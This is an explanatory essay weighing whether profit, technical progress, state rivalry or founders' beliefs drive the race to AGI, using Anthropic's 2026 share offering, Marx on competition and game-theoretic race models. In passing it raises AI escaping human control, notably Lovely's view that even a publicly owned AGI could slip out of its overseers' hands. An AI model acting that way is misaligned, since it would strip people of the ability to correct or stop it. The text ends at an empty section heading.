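# Profit or technical necessity: explanations of the race to artificial general intelligence

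## What it means to say that something drives the race

Several companies and at least two governments are trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. One camp blames profit, arguing that investors and market competition set the pace and that companies compromise on safety to keep up. Others think that technical progress, rivalry between states or the founders' convictions would produce much the same race under almost any economic system. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "AGI", "race", "drive" and "inevitable" in different senses.

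### What the racers are racing towards

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a definition by the labour market. A system qualifies when it beats people at the jobs employers pay for, so whoever gets there first has something that employers would buy in enormous quantities. Anyone who starts from this definition has already gone some way towards the view that money explains the race. (The charter's authors may simply have wanted a yardstick they could measure. They also wrote that AGI should benefit all of humanity.)

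Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, base their definition on psychology instead. They define AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten abilities, following the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and give each a tenth of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that a score does not directly predict how many jobs AI will automate.

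A system could do well under either definition and still fall short of the other. A model that remembers nothing from one day to the next might still do most of an accounting firm's work if somebody gave it the right files every morning. That would go a long way towards meeting OpenAI's definition. The model would not meet the psychological definition because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, it requires parity across the whole range of abilities and current systems are uneven. Conversely, a system with a perfect score under the psychological definition would have the general abilities of a well-educated adult, but not necessarily a tax lawyer's expertise.

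The literature on national rivalry uses a stricter definition of AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reserve the term for AI that pursues complex goals on its own over long periods and equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On the view they examine, such AI is worth racing for because it would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. States are the natural competitors for an advantage of that kind.

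By late 2026 the term AGI had become looser still. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He noted that the term no longer triggered clauses in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as it once had. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's new principles, published that April, had already put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, and the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent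 system would need far less data and computing power than today's machines.

Nobody stopped competing when Brockman announced the AGI era. That makes AGI look more like a direction of travel than a finishing line.

### Who is racing, and in what sense

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The American labs usually meant are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though Meta is also in contention. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Arena, a website where users compare unnamed models and vote, gives a rough picture of the field, though what users like is not quite the same as what the models can do. In its ranking for the third week of November, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places, Meta the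 fourth and Anthropic the seventh. The best Chinese model, from Moonshot AI, came 22nd, with Alibaba and Zhipu not far behind.

Whether these companies are in a race depends on how strictly the term is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI strictly, as letting the goal of getting there before others dominate one's decisions about frontier AI. They add that a race needs a clear end state, which is why "there is no GDP race". In July 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI was under way.

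The events of 2026 better fit a looser definition, in which a race is a competition where each party moves faster than it otherwise would because it expects to gain by getting ahead of the others. Such a race doesn't need a finishing line, because companies will hurry if customers, investors and talented staff go to whoever is ahead this quarter.

OpenAI had the stricter picture in mind in 2018. In its charter, it worried about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise works only if people can tell when a project is close, and a fuzzy, spiritual concept of AGI does not make this easier.

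### Four claims about profit

Someone who says that profit drives the race may mean that without the profit motive there would be no race, that the race would be slower, that it would aim at a different kind of AI, or that safety would not lag so far behind. People frequently treat these four claims as one, but evidence for one often does not support the others.

The claim about existence is the hardest to defend. People wanted to build thinking machines long before there was money in it. Musser describes the AGI researchers of the 1990s as an iconoclastic community working through an "AI winter", one of the field's periodic slumps. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that anyone who talked about real thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase". So profit did not create the ambition, but it may still have created the race, since a few underfunded enthusiasts do not amount to a race.

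The claim that private capital speeds up the arrival of AGI is much easier to believe, because training a frontier model takes vast amounts of compute (chips, data centres, electricity) and somebody has to pay for it. A person can think that AGI would come eventually under any system and that private capital has brought it forward by decades. For anyone worried about safety, that difference in timing matters more than whether AGI would have come anyway.

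*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) calls the choice between building tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a false one. It argues that agents that can do a whole job will outcompete tools that still need a human, so somebody will build them. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and was hiring engineers to do it. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer by developing some technologies ahead of others. Barnett and colleagues agree with the critics of profit that economic incentives select the kind of AI that gets built, but they think that nobody can change those incentives and that the result will be good.

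The claim about safety needs its own evidence, because any sort of racing can reduce safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that anyone who races is willing to give up some safety for a competitive advantage, and they are thinking mainly of governments. An army afraid of losing the next war might test its systems no more carefully than a company afraid of losing its customers. To blame profit in particular, one has to show that commercial pressure reduces safety in a way that rivalry in general would not.

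Many combinations of views about the race's cause, speed and safety are coherent. Someone could believe that AGI was coming anyway, that capital sped it up by twenty years, and that safety researchers needed those twenty years. Someone could also believe, though fewer people do, that capital created the race and then made it safer, because businesses avoid buying products that misbehave.

### Three senses of "inevitable"

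In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the line in *Human level AI is not inevitable* as a Silicon Valley mantra. The line doesn't explain how a technology goes from being possible to being built, and most of the argument is about that step.

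People who call AGI "inevitable" sometimes mean little more than that no law of nature prevents it. This is plausible, since human brains are physical objects with general intelligence. But we can't infer from this who will build AGI, when they will build it, or whether anyone will.

A much stronger claim is that any society would build artificial general intelligence. This is technical necessity, the idea that people will build a technology roughly when its ingredients exist, whoever is in charge. It belongs to technological determinism, the wider theory that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a related but more careful conjecture that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some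 possible technology could provide.

Bostrom qualifies the conjecture by allowing that funding one line of research over another can bring some capabilities sooner, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time, or not at all. Obtaining a capability also does not mean using it. So someone could accept the whole conjecture and still believe that profit explains the speed of the race and the neglect of safety.

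It is hard to draw practical conclusions from a claim that something is inevitable if the claim has no date. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) points out that "inevitable" on its own covers the entire future, and that human extinction is also inevitable on that timescale, which is no reason to hasten it. Borretti proposes asking whether something is inevitable within a stated number of years, and answers no for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within ten years. By Borretti's count there are in practice two frontier companies, both in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move slightly forward. If so few organisations can do something, and only at such expense, a government could plausibly stop them. Borretti's count is low (Gul counts three companies in the United States alone), but the argument still holds with a few more.

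There is also a conditional sense, in which AGI is bound to come as long as competitors remain. Lovely reports the version common inside AI labs, that if we don't build it, someone else will, and less responsibly. Barnett and colleagues rely on this sense more than their title suggests. They write that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the course of civilisation, and they argue that any nation that declines to adopt AI will fall behind. They also accept that bans and regulation can cause delay.

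A socialist critic could agree with nearly all of this but reject the word "unavoidable". The two sides would then agree on how the race works but not on whether anybody could change the conditions that produce it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and structural explanation

The usual model for "someone else will do it" is the prisoner's dilemma. Imagine two developers, each deciding whether to race or hold back. Each would most like to race while the other holds back, and would least like to hold back while the other races. In between, each prefers that both hold back rather than that both race. Now take either developer's point of view. If the other one holds back, racing wins the prize. If the other one races, racing avoids being left behind. Racing looks better in both cases, so both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. (A later section puts numbers on a race of this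 kind.)

This is a structural explanation, which appeals to a situation that would push most people in it the same way, whatever their motives. If a cautious chief executive replaced a reckless one, the incentives would stay the same. The structure need not be economic, although structural explanations are often mistaken for criticisms of capitalism. The prize in a prisoner's dilemma could be market share or military supremacy. *What if we just didn't build AGI* (2025) attributes the race to "systemic forces" and lists evolution alongside capitalism as a system that selects for competitive advantage.

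The model also depends on how the players rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that its ranking is wrong for AGI, because racing adds so much risk, even for the likely winner, that it serves nobody's interest. They add that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Borretti similarly argues that China's leaders can understand a shared catastrophe as well as anyone else. If each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone, the dilemma disappears, and the remaining problem is whether the two sides can trust each other. But people act on the ranking they believe in, so executives and generals who underestimate the dangers will race just as hard as if they were right.

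### Removing one cause at a time

A driver is a cause whose removal would make the race noticeably slower, safer or differently directed. We can test each of the four main candidates by imagining it gone, with the others still in place, and asking what would change.

- Capital: investors and companies pour money into AI because they expect profit, market share or a higher share price.
- Technical progress: each advance makes the next one cheaper and more obvious, so that somebody or other will take it.
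- States: governments, above all those of the United States and China, fear what a rival could do with AGI.
- Founders' beliefs: the people who run the labs think AGI is coming, and that it had better come from them.

Removing capital, for instance, means imagining that money still existed but nobody could get rich from AGI, while the scientific ideas, the rival governments and the true believers all remained. Governments might still pay for the data centres, but not as much or as soon. The race could easily exist without capital but move more slowly, so it helps to test each of the four claims separately.

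The test of removing a cause can mislead when two causes are each strong enough to keep the race going. Removing either one alone would not end the race, so a reader might wrongly conclude that neither matters. It helps to consider removing both as well, or to ask whether removing one would slow the race, as it usually would. Technical progress raises a different problem. The race would surely end if the methods stopped working, but a fire would also go out without oxygen, and people who ask what started a fire are rarely asking about oxygen. To count as a rival to the profit explanation, technical progress has to attract people to the race even when nobody is paying them, as well as make the race possible.

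The causes also reinforce one another. Founders who believe in AGI attract investors, the investors' money buys compute, compute produces better models, and better models alarm governments and win new believers. Removing one cause would therefore change some of the others: several decades without investors would have produced different science and probably different founders. Since nobody can rerun those decades, the evidence has to come from comparable cases, such as periods when money was scarce, labs with unusual owners, or moments when one pressure eased while the others continued.

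## The case that capital drives the race

The case that capital drives the race rests on what competition forces companies to do. A company must match its rivals' investment or lose its customers to them. The prize is very large, because the owners of a machine that could do anybody's job could collect part of what the world now pays in wages. Investors have already paid for a share of that prize, so the companies must grow quickly to justify the price. A company that slows down will therefore lose money, staff and compute to one that does not. Socialists have made this case most fully, but some free-market enthusiasts accept most of it and approve of the race it describes.

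### The coercive laws of competition

The first step comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) about the "coercive laws of competition" that press on every business owner from outside. In his example, a product sells for twelve pence until one workshop owner finds a method that doubles the workers' output, which lowers the value of each article, in materials and labour, to nine pence. By charging ten, the owner undercuts the other workshops and still makes an extra penny on every sale. Once the other workshops copy the method, the price falls to nine pence and the extra penny disappears. Any owner still using the old method then has to sell a twelve-penny product for nine pence.

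So innovating brings a business only a temporary reward, while failing to innovate can ruin it. Marx concluded that owners have to keep expanding their capital to preserve it, and that this has little to do with whether their intentions are good or bad.

Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the prospectus the company published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic plans to use this method to get ahead. Its revenue had grown by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but Mowshowitz calls this "not good growth". Part of the problem was that customers disliked several of its Claude models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

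Mowshowitz takes self-improvement to be the core of the business plan, and a business plan is better evidence than the risks listed in a prospectus. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot sue them later for failing to disclose one.

Competition does put pressure on frontier AI companies, but the pressure is weaker than Marx's arithmetic suggests. The workshops in his example all sold the same product, while frontier AI has only a few sellers and their models differ, so a company can fall behind for a while without going out of business. Anthropic, for example, still grew during its bad quarter.

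### The world's wages as the prize

Garrison Lovely brought the argument about AI and labour to a socialist readership in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* in 2024. Lovely wrote that a compliant AGI would be "the worker capitalists dream of". It would not take bathroom breaks or join a union, and its owner would pay only for computation, not wages.

Lovely, in *Obsolete* (2026), describes AGI as a machine that produces labour itself. Owners have always been able to replace some labour with capital, such as by buying a tractor to do the work of people with scythes, but they still needed some workers. AGI would remove that need. The companies are open about this ambition, as OpenAI's definition of AGI shows. Some workers already feel the effect. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, Jacobin's review of Lovely's book, mentions a friend of the reviewer, a software engineer who dreads hearing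 colleagues ask "Why don't you just give it to Claude?"

The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of that goes to workers. A company that could sell a substitute for any worker would have a market of at least $50 trillion a year, far larger than that of any ordinary product.

It is less clear who would collect the money. Lovely expects each running copy of a human-level model to be "wildly profitable", but that holds only while rivals cannot offer the same thing. If three companies sold equally good machine accountants, they would undercut one another until the price came close to the cost of the computing, and their extra profit would disappear like Marx's vanishing penny. Most of the saved wages would then go to the businesses that used to employ accountants, or to their customers. Labs therefore have a good reason to hurry, since only the leader can charge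 for its lead, but a lab that cannot stay ahead would earn far less than the world's wage bill.

Lovely acknowledges that some participants do not believe that replacing human labour is possible. The argument can still hold, because a company that rents out data centres collects its rent whether or not its tenants ever build AGI. It needs only tenants who believe in AGI, or whose investors do.

### Compulsion and greed

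The argument that AGI is the worker capitalists dream of has a more careful version that doesn't rely on greed. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, the first chapter of *Why We Fear AI*, compare modern industry to the enchanted brooms in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keep fetching water during a flood. The people who run an oil company appear to be in charge, but "no CEO, no board member is properly free to will otherwise". A chief executive who earns less than investors expect soon loses the job, and a company that earns less than its rivals loses its market. When an oil well is capital, its owners have to extract oil, which the technology alone only makes possible. Blix and Glimmer want readers to think of AI in the same way.

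Anthropic is a useful test, because its founders did not set out to be reckless. They left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, recounts, and five years later they were running one of the leading competitors. Greed explains this badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, still gives talks to employees of AI companies. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that people there keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" They mostly carry on. (High salaries may help, so greed isn't entirely out of the picture.)

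But Blix and Glimmer describe pressure from both shareholders and competitors, and Anthropic has largely blocked the first. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders who think the company is moving too slowly can sell, but they cannot remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

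No charter can stop customers from leaving, though. Nor can it keep the share price up, which matters to employees who own shares.

Anthropic has also shown more freedom than Blix and Glimmer's account allows. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A company that was not "free to will otherwise" would have agreed to the government's terms. The refusal evidently did not ruin the company, which completed the largest share offering in history nine months after Trump's order.

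Anthropic has shown less freedom over speed. Amodei told CNBC that the company had previously driven at 60 miles an hour, could drive at 200, and was choosing to drive at 90. If we take the comparison at face value, the company is showing real restraint but still moving 50% faster than before. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not limit the pace of its frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too.

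Blix and Glimmer argue that the compulsion to seek profit also underlies the familiar excuse that someone else will do it anyway. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers pose anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement makes the excuse harder to use casually, but it also suggests that Anthropic expects to need it.

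### Where the critics of capital disagree

Blix and Glimmer doubt that superintelligence is the real danger. They discuss the thought experiment in which an AI whose only aim is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. On their reading, people who tell this story are describing a company, since corporate boards already pursue "more" without limit, but they attribute the owner's drive to the tool. Fear of a superintelligent machine would then be largely fear of capitalism directed at the wrong target.

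Lovely thinks AI itself is dangerous. When left-wing friends say that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, Lovely finds this "not exactly reassuring", because a world that already fails to control its corporations is poorly prepared for something more capable. If Blix and Glimmer are right, changing who owns AI would remove most of the danger. Lovely thinks a publicly owned AGI could still escape human control, so the book calls for stopping the project altogether.

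In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that the companies take writing, art and personal data without asking, and rely on poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya to label data and screen out disturbing material. They hire so many of the field's scientists that they shape what the public knows about the technology. They justify all this by citing a mission to benefit humanity and the need to beat a worse empire.

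Hao describes AI companies as having more choice than the owners in Marx's account. OpenAI decided to pursue progress by building ever larger models, and others followed, although smaller and more specialised systems could have done much useful work at a lower cost. So Hao's thesis mainly concerns the kind of AI that companies build and who suffers for it. A reader could accept it and still doubt that competition compelled OpenAI to begin. Hao also gives much weight to the almost religious belief in AGI among OpenAI's staff, a separate cause from the investors' money.

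### What investors have paid for

Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. A 10% annual return on that sum would require profits of about $700 billion a year, not counting the cost of replacing worn-out chips. That is an enormous amount for one industry to earn, but it is less than 2% of the world's wages, so an investor who expects AI to replace paid labour could find the spending reasonable.

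Mills infers that the labs must outpace their competitors to earn that return, but this does not follow from the size of the investment alone. AI companies could in principle repay their investors by selling today's models to more people. The need for better models comes from the first step of the argument, because customers can switch to a rival or to a cheaper open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Goldman's figure is also a forecast, and it covers computing for serving ordinary customers as well as for training the next frontier model.

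In its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic was taking in about $67 billion a year with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so the closing price valued it at roughly 26 times its annual revenue and 240 times its annual operating profit.

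Suppose those investors hope for a return of 10% a year for five years, all of it from a rising share price. After five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.8 trillion. If investors then valued it at only 25 times its operating profit, that profit would have to be about $113 billion a year, or fifteen times what it is now. The numbers depend on my choice of 10% and 25, but any plausible choice requires very rapid growth.

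Few companies, however, have been better able to afford a pause than Anthropic. Investors who bought shares in its public offering cannot take their money back from the company. Mowshowitz reports that before the offering Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total, still had $131 billion on hand, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the offering raised another $81.3 billion and a private sale raised $26 billion.

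Anthropic's contracts constrain it more than its share price does. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Even if it spent all its cash and the proceeds of the two share sales on this, it would still need more than $550 billion from future customers or investors, so it has in effect ordered compute for growth that has not happened yet. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to cash and pay. Without that calculation, a company might discover during a safety scare that it could not afford to stop.

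A company can choose not to go public, but staying private would not free OpenAI from the investors it already has. In September, Sam Altman called a stock market listing of OpenAI "ill-advised", according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, although Mills wrote a week later that OpenAI was preparing for one.

Debt creates stricter pressure, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". (In circular financing, a supplier usually invests in a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products.) The Bank expected the hyperscalers, the giant technology companies that run most of the world's cloud computing, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds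 in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports.

A hyperscaler that has borrowed to build data centres needs customers for them, so a lab that slowed down would cause trouble for the hyperscaler and its lenders. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI. That gives pension funds and finance ministries a reason to dislike a slowdown, even if they have no interest in AGI.

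The Bank was assessing financial stability, though, so it did not examine whether debt makes labs less careful. Most of the hyperscalers also have large profits from other businesses, which can support them through a bad year. Debt can end a race as well as prolong it, since lenders who lose confidence stop lending. If that happened and the race slowed sharply, it would be strong evidence that capital had been driving the race.

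### Whether any competition would do the same

Lovely shared the Jacobin essay in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. One reader raised a good objection. The reader agreed that capitalist competition makes safety harder but denied that capitalism is special, pointing out that the Soviet Union built dangerous weapons without it and that the Chinese state directs much of China's AI investment. The reader thought capitalism probably speeds AI up, but not by enough to make the economic system worth focusing on.

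Lovely conceded part of this. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview for the essay, and Lovely replied that the essay described the world as it is and made few claims about other systems. But Lovely also argued that companies have stronger reasons than governments to pursue AGI. A company that automates its workforce keeps the savings and leaves others to support the people who lost their jobs. A government wants growth and military power, but it also has to care about stability and popular support, which AGI could threaten. For the same reason, governments are more likely to make sacrifices to reduce a risk that everyone faces.

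This is a fair description of governments in peacetime. The Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money over more than a decade, and Goldman's forecast implies spending over four times that total on AI every year. No government has paid for a civilian technology on that scale. But at the height of the Second World War, the United States devoted around 40% of its economy to the military. So private capital probably makes the race faster than peacetime governments would, but a sufficiently frightened government might match it.

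Lovely also finds it interesting that the leading labs are all corporations. I would expect that in any country where corporations do most of the advanced engineering, so it is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere.

 

Some Marxists reply more boldly that the Soviet Union was itself a kind of capitalist enterprise. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist, argued in the 1940s that military competition with the West forced it to accumulate capital just as a market forces a company to. This argument saves Marx's law only by conceding most of the objection, because if an arms race between states counts as capitalism, blaming capitalism for the AI race no longer means blaming markets, investors or profit.

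### Whether markets punish waste and danger

The fear of losing money, which a defender of markets might expect to make investors restrain a reckless company, can instead intensify the race to be first. Investors who fear that most AI companies will never earn their money back may still want to own the one that does. They certainly react to the prospect of waste. The companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, though prices later partly recovered. Anthropic's record offering took place that same week.

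Danger is harder for a market to punish. Mills reports that some people, including Trump, point to liability as a deterrent, since courts can make a company pay for an unsafe product or even convict its executives. A reader of Lovely's forum post argued that nobody has much incentive to build a ruthless AI on purpose if it would predictably harm its makers, and that today's language models mostly accept correction. The reader conceded that ruthless AI might still arise by accident, but said that anyone who claims this needs to argue for it rather than assume it.

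The market defence works reasonably well for ordinary harms, since a company whose model deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer. It works badly for catastrophes, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does to other people. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a harm can't be insured, the company pays no premium that rises with the risk.

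Extinction is the extreme case. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet the shares rose by 17% on their first day. Some buyers may have thought the warning was exaggerated, or that Anthropic was the safest of the labs. But even a buyer who fully believed the warning had no financial reason to avoid the shares, because human extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

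### Writers who welcome the speed

Another participant in the forum discussion argued that capitalism should advance AI faster than other systems. AI progress depends mainly on accumulating computers, and capitalism lets people own computers and keep the income from them. A central planner could spend 20% of national output on chips but would gain little personally from being right, while private owners who expect huge returns already have a reason to invest. The participant mostly counted this in capitalism's favour, but said that anyone who thinks rapid AI progress is bad can read the same argument as a case for restraining capitalism.

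The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is much less measured, writing in a passage of the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" quoted by Lovely that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the preventable deaths "a form of murder". He treats the benefits of speed as certain and leaves out any deaths it might cause. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett complains more modestly that the case for slowing AI depends on many uncertain and questionable empirical assumptions. Barnett, who wrote the Mechanize essay with two others, co-founded an AI start-up and so has money at stake, though that alone does not make the complaint wrong.

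These writers agree with Lovely that capital makes AI arrive sooner, but disagree about whether it will be safe and how much people lose by waiting. The forum reader who called capitalism "a good servant but a bad master" stood between them, objecting only to *unfettered* capitalism. That position assumes that a government could restrain the companies without losing the benefits of competition, and Blix and Glimmer's account of capital gives us reason to doubt that.

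## How competition can trade safety for speed

Competition can push a company into risks that its managers understand and would rather avoid. In an example with invented numbers, two labs are trying to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each lab can be careful or fast. If both choose the same approach, each wins half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. Speed also raises the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both labs with nothing, from 5% if both are careful to 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are.

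If both are careful, each lab has a 95% chance of escaping catastrophe and then an even chance of winning 100, so on average it can expect 47.5. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab expects | 47.5 | 17 |
| Fast lab expects | 68 | 37.5 |

Going fast has the higher expected payoff in both columns, so both labs go fast. Each lab's expected payoff is then 37.5, which is 10 less than if both had been careful, and a catastrophe is five times as likely. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Warning the labs about the danger wouldn't help, because they already know the odds.

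Now suppose that the labs split the prize evenly, whoever finishes first. Against a careful rival, a lab can expect 47.5 if it is careful and 42.5 if it goes fast (half the prize, with an 85% chance of surviving to collect it). Against a fast rival, it can expect 42.5 if it is careful and 37.5 if it goes fast. Being careful is better in both cases, so the race ends, although the technology, the danger and the total prize are the same as before.

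The prize doesn't have to be split equally to end the race. With these numbers, a winner's share below about 60% is enough. The labs hurry because the winner gets more than the loser. Making the prize ten times larger wouldn't change their choices, since every number in the table would grow by the same factor.

This example is a problem for the simplest argument that profit drives the race. Both labs want money just as much when they share the prize, so wanting money doesn't start this race unless the market also pays much more to whoever arrives first. The numbers would be the same if the prize were power instead of money, so the example can't show that capitalism is to blame.

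### The first model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI was founded. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

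In this model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Profit plays no special part in these values.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the true state of AI research at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that win more dangerous. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least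 *en*.

With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five teams and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity. Enmity has the same effect here as the gap between winning and losing in the two-lab example. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI would have been such a step.

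In this model, the race is more dangerous when every team's capability is public, because the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety if the gap is small. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

### Whether more competitors mean more danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception can arise when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field, so extra teams make the race safer when capability matters enough.

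Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the same trade-off with budgets. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe but takes longer. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry as a whole spends more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

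An earlier paper by one of the three, Polborn (2025), reached a different result about the number of competitors. It models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everybody's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. So the theory gives more support to the claim that having a rival is dangerous than to the claim that each additional rival increases the danger.

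Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only in markets below a critical size. In larger markets, they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

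Suppose each of the two labs loses a further 160 in a catastrophe, on top of the lost prize, because the people who run it want to live. If both go fast, each now expects to lose 2.5, and both would be better off if AGI were impossible. Both still go fast, because a lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Against a fast rival, a careful lab would expect to lose 7 instead of 2.5, and against a careful rival, it would expect to gain 39.5 instead of 44. Being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only when the extra loss exceeds 205.

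An executive can therefore sincerely fear AGI and still be right, in a narrow sense, to keep building it. The University of Chicago article applies this reasoning to AI leaders who warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that such leaders may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. But this explanation works only if the executives' fear is moderate, since executives who were frightened enough would slow down even if their rivals did not.

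In this model, AGI always arrives sooner when investors give each firm more resources, but the effect on the chance of doom changes direction at the critical market size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because a firm with enough compute can spend some of it on safety. The remedy Dziuda describes, which critics of corporate power may dislike, is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

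### When firms would hold back together

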